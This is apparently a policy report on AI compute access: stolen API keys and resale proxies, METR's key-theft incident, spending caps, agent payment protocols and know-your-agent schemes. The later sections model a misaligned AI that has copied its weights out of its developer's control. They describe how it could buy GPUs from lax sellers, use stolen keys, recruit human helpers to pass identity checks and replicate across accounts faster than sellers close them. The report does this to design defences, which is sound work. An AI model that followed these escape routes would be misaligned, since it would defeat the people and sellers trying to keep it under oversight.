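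Nobody knows how many working keys are in criminal hands, but two counts give some idea. The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google API keys exposed online. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes a file of data stolen by malware from 5,871 computers in 162 countries, which criminals released as a free sample in August. Okta found 24 API keys for AI services in the file that still worked, or one for every 245 computers. The criminals may have removed the most valuable keys before giving the file away.

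The file also contained session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a website. A thief who copies one can get into the account without a password or a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone. There were 561 tokens for Anthropic, of which 164 had not yet expired, though an unexpired token may be useless if the company has cancelled it. Okta says it found AI-related tokens on most of the computers, but that count includes any Google login, which most people use for email.

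Stolen accounts with administrator rights are worse than stolen keys. Unit 42 says thieves use these accounts to create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off the alerts that would warn the owner.

Companies can sue resellers of stolen keys. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group, accusing it of stealing keys from Azure OpenAI customers and selling access along with software for bypassing the models' safety filters. A federal court in Virginia allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Two months later Microsoft named four of the accused, who it said lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Collecting damages from people in four countries would probably be harder than seizing the website.

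### Why METR didn't notice

Unlike most victims of key theft, METR has published a detailed account of its own mistakes. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in the app silently switched off the login page, leaving the server open to anyone for several days. An intruder got one of the agents to reveal its API key and used it for three weeks.

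METR gives three reasons why it took so long to notice. Its staff often run tests that use huge numbers of tokens, so they were used to odd error messages about usage limits, many of which meant nothing. Its dashboard at the time did not show all users when requests were hitting those limits. And the developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no rising bill to notice, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

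All three reasons follow from METR being a trusted customer with generous access. This is a weakness in any scheme that gives verified customers higher limits, because the more a seller trusts an account, the more a thief can do with its key before something looks wrong. A new OpenAI customer can spend $500 a month, which the buyer in the account-cost model would use up in 25 minutes. She could continue for a week with a top-tier customer's key.

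The stolen key worked only for models that anyone can pay to use. METR also has access to unreleased models and to models without the usual safeguards, and it protects those keys more strictly. In May it received a tip that it was being targeted by hackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search its systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and tried to trick its staff. METR found no sign that they reached any non-public data. A developer that limits a dangerous model to a few trusted testers still depends on each tester to protect its keys.

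After the theft, METR cancelled the researcher's access, replaced the exposed credentials and alerted the developer. It now reviews public apps before its researchers release them and has added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

### What an anonymous buyer gets from a proxy

On paper, a proxy is a very good deal for someone who wants a lot of model output without identity checks. At Poison Claude's advertised prices, the $2.6 million token bill in the account-cost model would fall to between $130,000 and $390,000. The buyer would not need to open any accounts, because the operator opens them and spreads the cost across its customers.

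Her access can be interrupted, because developers close accounts and victims cancel keys, sometimes within hours. Customers of a large pool don't notice, because the software moves their requests to the next key, but a small pool may stop working. She also shares the pool's capacity with strangers, and the operator decides who has to wait. The most serious problem for her may be that she cannot be sure which model she is getting. If half the answers come from a model with 7 billion parameters, she has bought far less capacity than she would expect from the token count.

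A proxy's operator can read everything a buyer sends. Okta points out that a proxy has to see prompts to forward them, and that operators have a reason to keep them. ChinaTalk describes selling these logs as an important source of extra income for the services. Unit 42 says operators may also search customers' sessions for passwords and keys. A buyer who uses a proxy to hide from Anthropic therefore exposes her project to an operator whose business depends on breaking contracts.

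A proxy hides who is asking, but the developer usually still sees the prompts and can refuse a request for malicious code. It can no longer judge a request by what the same person asked before, because thousands of people's requests arrive mixed together under changing accounts. Kirk points out that if somebody uses a stolen account for an attack, the investigation leads first to the account's owner.

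These services sell output from popular hosted models, which may be all that a fraudster or a distiller wants. None of them will run a customer's own weights, so anyone who needs machines to run a particular model would have to use a stolen or borrowed cloud account with a GPU quota.

### Caps and short-lived keys

Much of this theft depends on keys that work forever, from anywhere, without a spending limit. Sellers could change all three defaults.

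Willison wants the simplest change, a strict cap that stops his apps once they have spent an amount he chose. OpenAI, Anthropic and others already let customers limit spending on a key, according to Okta, but customers have to set the limit themselves. If the seller had set a default cap of ten times a customer's usual monthly spending, the Mexican firm's cap would have been $1,800, which would have reduced its loss by 98%. The thief would have reached that amount in a little over an hour, so the seller would also need to add up usage within minutes. A day's delay could have added another $40,000 to the loss.

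Usage caps can hurt honest customers. According to Unit 42, many providers don't limit accounts because customers can't predict how much they will use and don't want their work interrupted. An online shop that hits its cap on its busiest day might well prefer a large bill. This is a good reason to let customers raise their caps, but a weak reason to start accounts without one. Thieves with administrator rights remove limits, so raising a cap should probably require a fresh login with a second factor, and perhaps a short delay.

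Sellers may lack a strong reason to introduce caps and alerts, because they often don't pay for the theft. A seller usually loses money when a buyer pays with a stolen card, but when somebody uses a stolen key, the seller bills the real customer. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering the money, and Google had given the Mexican firm no relief when Tech Newsday reported on it. Sellers would probably act sooner if they had to absorb unauthorised charges above a certain amount, as banks in many countries must with stolen cards. But some customers would then claim theft to escape bills they had run up themselves, and others would look after their keys less carefully.

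Short-lived keys are the other main proposal. Okta recommends that a program prove its identity to receive a token that works for a limited time, perhaps an hour. Someone who finds an expired token in published code can't use it. At the METR thief's rate, a token that lasted an hour would be worth $1,190 instead of $600,000.

But a program needs some lasting secret to request each new token, and a thief who controls the computer can take that too. Short-lived tokens might not have helped METR much, since the intruder had given itself lasting access to the server. They would help much more when keys are left in published code. Okta, which sells software that issues short-lived tokens, claims they have become nearly as convenient as permanent keys, but developers who have to rewrite working programs may disagree.

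Customers can also restrict a key to their own network addresses, which makes it useless to a proxy elsewhere. This works better for a company with an office and a data centre than for a developer whose app runs on rented servers with changing addresses. A newer technique ties a browser session's token to one device. Chrome has supported it on Windows since March 2026, but websites have to adopt it too.

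These measures don't stop operators from opening accounts themselves. To prevent that, Okta recommends that AI companies require new users to set up a passkey, a credential stored on the user's device that phishing cannot capture. Okta has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but this is modest evidence that they would help, since fraudsters don't need passkeys while most services don't ask for them. Sellers could also check customers' identity documents before giving them credits. Some students and hobbyists would lose their free trial, but the check seems a fair condition for a $100 credit, and even more so for a start-up credit of $100,000.

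### Duties on resellers

Authorised resellers could do more to identify their users, and developers have leverage over them through their contracts. A developer could require a routing platform to verify anyone who spends above a threshold, say $500 a month, and to attach a pseudonymous user ID to each request. The developer could then apply its limits and screening to each user separately, and an investigator with legal authority could ask the platform for a user's name.

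This would not burden small users, but the developer would learn how many customers a reseller has and what each of them does. Many developers also sell directly, so resellers would be giving this information to a competitor. A buyer could also stay under the threshold by splitting purchases among several resellers, unless the resellers shared records. Access is also often resold several times. A travel agency may use a chatbot from a software firm, which buys output from a routing platform, which buys it from a host. It makes little sense for the host to check the traveller's identity. The duty would have to fall on the last company in the chain whose customer consumes a large amount.

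Such a rule would not bind an unauthorised proxy, but it could make accounts more expensive for proxies to obtain and let developers treat a request without a valid code as suspicious. Lenhard expects identity checks by Anthropic and others to shift the abuse to companies that build on their models and offer chatbots anyone can use without an account. A proxy operator can pass its customers' questions through a shop's help chatbot, and the shop pays. Willison says the fear of such bills already makes him cautious about putting his own AI apps online.

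Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing demand by having developers offer academics cheaper access and having researchers in restricted countries work with co-authors elsewhere who can run the official models. In the LessWrong discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, one contributor describes proxies as a lifeline because Anthropic has been cracking down on people who use VPNs. Another doubts that proxy customers would pay full price if they could, after getting used to paying a tenth of it. Both may be right about different people. Official access would probably win over researchers who need to know which model they tested, but it would appeal much less to people who came for the discount and not at all to those who came for anonymity.

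## Software that buys its own computing power

An investigator with enough time and legal authority might find proxy customers who want anonymity, because they are people. Software can also buy computing power, and sometimes there may be no person behind the purchase.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running code or filling in web forms, with little human help. An automated buyer is any software, whether an AI agent or something simpler, that decides what computing power to buy and completes the purchase without a person approving it, regardless of whose money it spends or whose name is on the account.

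### Four automated buyers

An online shop runs a purchasing agent that compares the prices of three clouds every hour and rents GPUs for the shop's help chatbot, within a budget set by the finance department. The agent is an automated buyer because nobody approves each rental, and the shop would be responsible for anything the agent did. Most automated buyers are probably like this one. A seller that banned all automated buyers would lose good customers and prevent very little harm.

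A student gives an agent $300 of credit and asks it to train a small model over the weekend. By Sunday it has rented machines from a company she has never heard of. She is the accountable owner, even though the seller knows more than she does about what she has bought.

A developer could build an agent that earns money by publishing articles and pays for its own server from a cryptocurrency wallet, and the agent could keep running after he loses interest in it. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent system that can acquire and allocate the resources it needs to keep running, without ongoing human participation. They think no complete example exists yet, though people have built partial ones.

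A software company gives a coding agent access to its cloud account. The agent, pursuing aims that nobody gave it, rents extra machines and runs copies of its own model on them. The definition covers this case because software decided to rent the machines, but it looks like an ordinary purchase by an honest firm in the seller's records.

| Automated buyer | Who would answer for it | Who could stop it | What an identity check would find |
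|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's purchasing agent | The firm | The firm or the seller | The firm |
| Agent spending a student's money | The student | The student, once she looks, or the seller | The student |
| Agent whose owner has gone | Perhaps nobody within reach | The seller | An outdated name, or none |
| Misaligned model in a verified account | The customer | The customer, once it notices, or the seller | An honest customer |

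Identity checks might catch an agent whose owner is gone, at least if the seller repeats them. They are nearly useless against a misaligned model using a verified account, because the check correctly identified the account holder.

### How agents pay

The payment protocol x402 uses a long-standing but rarely used web server reply, 402, which means "Payment Required". A program asks a server for something, the server replies with a price and payment instructions, and the program pays and asks again. According to Cloudflare's *x402*, the program needs no account, session or API key. Coinbase contributed the protocol, and in July the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a 40-member body to look after it.

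Removing the account makes buying easier, but most of the seller's controls, such as rate limits, spending caps and screening, apply to accounts. A seller could limit each wallet instead, but software can create another wallet at almost no cost.

Some sellers of computing power already accept these payments. GPU-Bridge, which resells more than 95 models and other services from eight companies, advertises x402 as a way for agents to operate "without human co-signing". At least one GPU cloud has also taken x402 payments, but it advertised only hundreds of H100s, so a buyer who wanted 400 might take most of its stock.

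Payment cards keep a person closer to the purchase. *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026) describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in April 2025, which gives an agent a digital credential tied to one user and requires the agent to be registered before it can pay. It also cites Forrester's view in late 2025 that truly autonomous card-style payments did not yet exist, because agents mostly searched and compared while people did the buying. Since then, banks across Europe have completed live test purchases by agents, according to Biometric Update's *Identity sector moves to close trust gap in agentic commerce*. Customers authorised the agents beforehand, so the purchases still had an accountable owner.

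### How a seller could identify an agent

Some researchers and payment companies want sellers to verify software agents as well as customers, a practice called "know your agent." *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) divides this into five checks, including who operates the agent, which legal person is responsible for it, what it is able to do, what it is allowed to do, and who can pause it or fix problems. The checks have to continue after sign-up because an agent can change its tools or model.

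Several schemes could supply parts of this information.

| Scheme | Who issues or publishes it | What it could tell a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent | Mastercard | The agent has registered, and a cardholder authorised the purchase |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | The agent is one that Visa recognises |
| Agentic Mobile Protocol | Ant International, a payments company | The agent has an identity and certified permissions |
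| x401 | Proof, an identity company, for use with any issuer's credentials | Who authorised the agent's actions |
| AgentKit | World, a crypto project co-founded by Sam Altman | A verified, unique person has lent the agent their credential |
| National agent identities | Planned in Estonia and China | Depends on the final rules |

Mastercard, Visa and Ant are trying to make their agent protocols work together by linking each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation, according to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. But PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win, so a GPU seller might have to support several.

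The sign-up rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Hetzner, Vast.ai and Runpod do not appear to require any of these credentials. A smaller seller may require one, but that would be unusual.

A seller could ask for payment and proof of authorisation in the same exchange. Proof and Circle, a stablecoin company, planned to show in October how open identity and payment protocols can work together, according to PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026). World's AgentKit already works with x402, as The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports. A seller using either could let a program buy a small amount of output without a credential but require one above a certain amount.

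Governments have done less. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that no digital identity framework in force covers AI agents. A draft law in Vietnam would link software to the identity of its owner or lawful manager, and the US standards agency NIST has begun work on digital identity for agents. Neither effort would let a seller check whether an agent is staying within the authority its owner gave it.

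A seller also needs something to check a credential against. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry that would let a bank or seller trace an agent to its owner. The registry, which does not exist yet, would be modelled on the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. The paper estimates that a check would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. That delay is negligible when renting a machine but noticeable on every short API request, so a seller would probably check once and save the result.

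Counting agents is also harder than counting people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that one operator can run many copies of an agent that look independent, at almost no extra cost. A credential that counts the people behind the agents avoids this problem, but it shows only that a person lent it, and that person may not be watching what the agent does. The misaligned model in the software company's account could use the company's genuine credential.

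### The argument for denial

Now suppose that a misaligned AI system has copied its weights out of its developer's control and needs somewhere to run. The case that customer checks would keep it small has five premises:

1. It needs far more inference capacity than it has.
2. It has to buy that capacity from sellers who check their customers.
3. The checks require a person, and it cannot supply one.
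4. Usage limits keep each account small.
5. Screening closes its accounts faster than it can replace them.

The argument works only if all of these conditions hold at every seller with enough machines, because a single careless seller with a few hundred GPUs could undermine the checks at many others.

### How much capacity it needs

An AI model needs hardware to run. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centres among five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced system would need to operate worldwide, along with networks, power, factories and robots. To do the work of thousands of people, a system would need to run many copies of itself, and each copy of a large model takes several accelerators. It would also compete with companies that have far more GPUs.

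An agent needs much less computing just to keep running. A compressed copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fits on one machine with eight H100s, which costs $576 a day at $3 per GPU-hour. An agent that buys output from a hosted model can spend even less. Qu and colleagues cite a reported running cost of about a dollar an hour for the MiniMax M2.5 model under certain configurations. Some kinds of harm, such as stealing one important password, also need little computing.

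The premise is therefore much stronger for growth than for survival, because a system could stay at one or two copies for months and look like a small start-up.

### Where it could get the capacity

Large clouds own much of the best hardware and are the most likely to review a large order. A buyer looking for hundreds of GPUs elsewhere faces a shortage, high prices, and many small sellers with a few machines each.

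Money may be a bigger obstacle for these agents than identity checks. Qu and colleagues say an agent can support itself only if its expected revenue covers its costs for inference, tools, cloud machines, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite one agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Renting 400 GPUs at $3 an hour costs about $200,000 a week, a thousand times as much. They also cite a 2025 test in which agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably do better on both measures.

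Some agents have made more money from publicity. A chatbot called Truth Terminal became a crypto millionaire, at least on paper, after it attracted public interest. A million dollars would rent 400 GPUs for about five weeks, though selling that much of an obscure coin would probably lower its price.

Several GPU sellers ask for little more than an email address and a small deposit, and some accept cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources in general. This is a fair description of the less careful sellers but slightly overstated for computing power as a whole, since some sellers' payment processors require identity checks and the big cloud providers expect payment by card or invoice.

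A system could also avoid buying computing power by using stolen access keys, whose owners can take weeks to notice the theft, or by running on hacked computers. In both cases, the seller has no new customer to check. But the system can lose access to these sources without warning, and a large model runs slowly when split across ordinary computers connected over the internet.

Cloud providers also can't check who uses the many GPUs outside the rental market, in gaming PCs, university laboratories and second-hand shops. But holding the compressed copy of DeepSeek-V3 would take 17 gaming cards with 24 GB each, and somebody would have to buy, connect and power them. At about 450 watts per card, they could draw more than seven kilowatts. That might be feasible for one copy with a human helper, but a few hundred copies would need a building and staff.

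### Whether it could supply a person

There is fairly strong evidence today that identity checks hinder software from buying its own computing power. Software has no passport or face to present for a document-and-selfie check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that evaluations found AI models could carry out many of the steps needed to acquire computing resources, but that identity checks were among the remaining gaps.

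The strongest objection to identity checks is that software could recruit a person to pass them. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. A helper might not know what the account was for, or might know and sympathise. People already lend their identities to account resellers for a few dollars, so a system with money could use an existing market. A misaligned model running in an honest customer's verified account doesn't need a helper, because the customer has already passed the check.

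But a helper might expose the system, demand more money, or change the account's password and keep the credit.

Better image generation could also weaken the selfie step, though the government tests described earlier suggest that document checks are already the weaker part.

### Whether limits would keep accounts small

The best support for this premise is that AWS sets a default quota of zero GPUs in its European Sovereign Cloud and reviews requests for more.

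Usage limits at OpenAI and Anthropic rise automatically, so a system that could wait two months and pay its bills would look like a good customer. Limits also do little where there are no accounts, as with the x402 payment protocol.

The size of a limit also matters less for software than for a person, because a program can easily keep track of the logins, payments and work for 200 accounts, which a person would find tedious. Low limits would still give sellers more accounts to compare.

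### Whether sellers could close accounts fast enough

Qu and colleagues describe a threshold for whether an agent that can pay for itself keeps running. If it runs on one rented machine, it stops when the host closes its account, however much money it has. If it can start copies on other machines, it persists as long as new copies appear faster than hosts shut down old ones.

How the replacements arrive makes a large difference. Suppose that human helpers open a fixed number of accounts each day. The number open at any time then settles at

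accounts opened per day × average lifetime in days

If each running copy of the software can open accounts by itself, new accounts open faster as the number of open accounts grows. The total grows exponentially if each account leads, on average, to more than one new account before it closes, and shrinks exponentially if it leads to fewer than one.

| How replacements arrive | Accounts last 9 days on average | Accounts last 3 days on average |
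|---|---|---|
| Helpers open two accounts a day | Settles at 18 accounts | Settles at 6 accounts |
| Each account leads to a new one every 6 days | Doubles about every 12 days | Halves about every 4 days |

These numbers are illustrative, and a shortage of money or GPUs would eventually end the growth. But they show how identity checks and screening can complement each other. If every account needs a new human face, the system stays in the first row, where the worst outcome is a fixed number of accounts. Without that requirement, the number of accounts grows unless sellers close them faster than new ones open.

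Sellers have some advantages over this software. Copies of one model are likely to work in similar ways, so a seller that finds one can look for the rest. Closing all their accounts on the same day is much more effective than closing them one by one.

However, a copy running on a rented machine would look like an honest customer's inference. Anthropic's mass ban of Alibaba accounts also showed how quickly traffic can move to another pool. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. In that case, a seller would need to restrict accounts automatically and accept more false alarms.

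### What changes as systems improve

The premise that the system cannot supply a person will probably weaken most as systems become more capable. A more capable system could be more persuasive, earn more money to pay helpers, and produce better forgeries. Eventually it might run a real business whose employees believe they work for an ordinary company. A provider checking that customer would find a registered firm, a director with a valid passport, and a plausible reason to rent GPUs.

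Screening is harder to predict, because sellers would also have better AI for examining accounts. The system has to avoid detection at many sellers, but it can study their responses and adjust. Its need for computing power could also rise or fall, because a better model may get more done with each token, while a larger one needs more accelerators per copy.

Whether sellers check customers and keep usage limits low depends mainly on laws and business decisions. Better models do not by themselves weaken these controls, but a model skilled at hacking can take over accounts and machines without buying anything.

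Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about inference controls in general, finding them ready for use only when the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capabilities. Customer checks are therefore likely to be most useful against the first systems that try to escape control, because those systems may still be clumsy.

Qu and colleagues conclude that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". That seems right if one copy on a private computer counts as existence, but it matters a great deal to everyone else whether there is one copy or ten thousand.

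### What delay would be worth

Even if a system could eventually get past every check, slowing it down could help. Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. His proposed responses to a hostile system start with closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, then escalate to cutting off computing infrastructure and, in the worst cases, shutting down power and factories. Closing accounts is much cheaper than any such shutdown, so it is valuable to catch a system while closing accounts is still enough.

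In the example where accounts double every 12 days, delaying the system by 24 days would leave it a quarter as large when defenders were ready to act. This benefit depends on someone looking for the system. If defenders begin only when it reaches a certain size, a delay postpones the problem but may not make it smaller.

Delay can also give software companies time to fix weaknesses that the system was exploiting, and give developers time to build better tools for detecting it. The value of this extra time depends on whether defenders improve faster than the system does.

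Customer checks could also be useful after an emergency. Gruetzemacher notes that a hostile system might leave dormant copies that start again when emergency measures end. Governments cannot keep data centres switched off for long, but sellers can check new customers indefinitely.

He also expects strong defences to discourage an AI system from trying to take control, because it could be less sure of succeeding. This is possible, but it assumes the system plans carefully and judges its chances well, so it is a weaker reason to adopt customer checks than the extra time they might provide.

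### What traceability would be worth

*Infinite Potential*, from the policy institute RAND, describes a meeting of senior US officials that RAND simulated about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly identifying the attacker emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. A government that mistook a rogue system for a foreign military could respond very dangerously.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) classifies know-your-customer rules mainly as a way to make the use of computing power visible and auditable. The paper's aim is to enable a pause in training very powerful models, but the customer records would also help find a model that is already running.

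Even if the name on an account is invented, the seller knows which machines the account rented, when it used them, where its logins came from and what payment method it used. Investigators trying to stop a rogue system would need the locations of its copies more urgently than a name. If someone opened the account for the system, investigators could also question that person.

Many blockchains are public, so when software pays for computing power in cryptocurrency, investigators can often see other payments from the same wallet, some of which may have gone to other GPU sellers. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a wallet at the protocol level, but issuers of some stablecoins (cryptocurrencies that track an ordinary currency) can freeze coins held in a particular wallet.

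Qu and colleagues suggest that courts should be able to seize the funds of an agent whose owner has gone, while people who helped deploy it or profited from it remain liable. They also consider giving such agents a limited legal status, so that a court could fine them or require them to carry insurance, but warn that full legal personhood could let people escape responsibility by blaming their software. Sellers' records would be important because the original deployer may be the only person left to sue.

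Traceability may be most useful when a misaligned model is using a verified customer's account, where identity checks prevent almost nothing. The seller can contact the customer and ask whether somebody meant to rent 64 GPUs overnight. It could automate this by requiring a person to touch a physical security key whenever rentals exceed a ceiling the customer has chosen. Gruetzemacher recommends similar "circuit breakers" for accidents. These would stop activity automatically and be easy to reset, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sudden fall.

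This would sometimes inconvenience honest firms. An online shop whose purchasing agent needed more machines at three in the morning might have to wake somebody up to approve them. The shop could avoid most interruptions by setting a higher limit in advance, but a misaligned agent could then rent more machines without approval.
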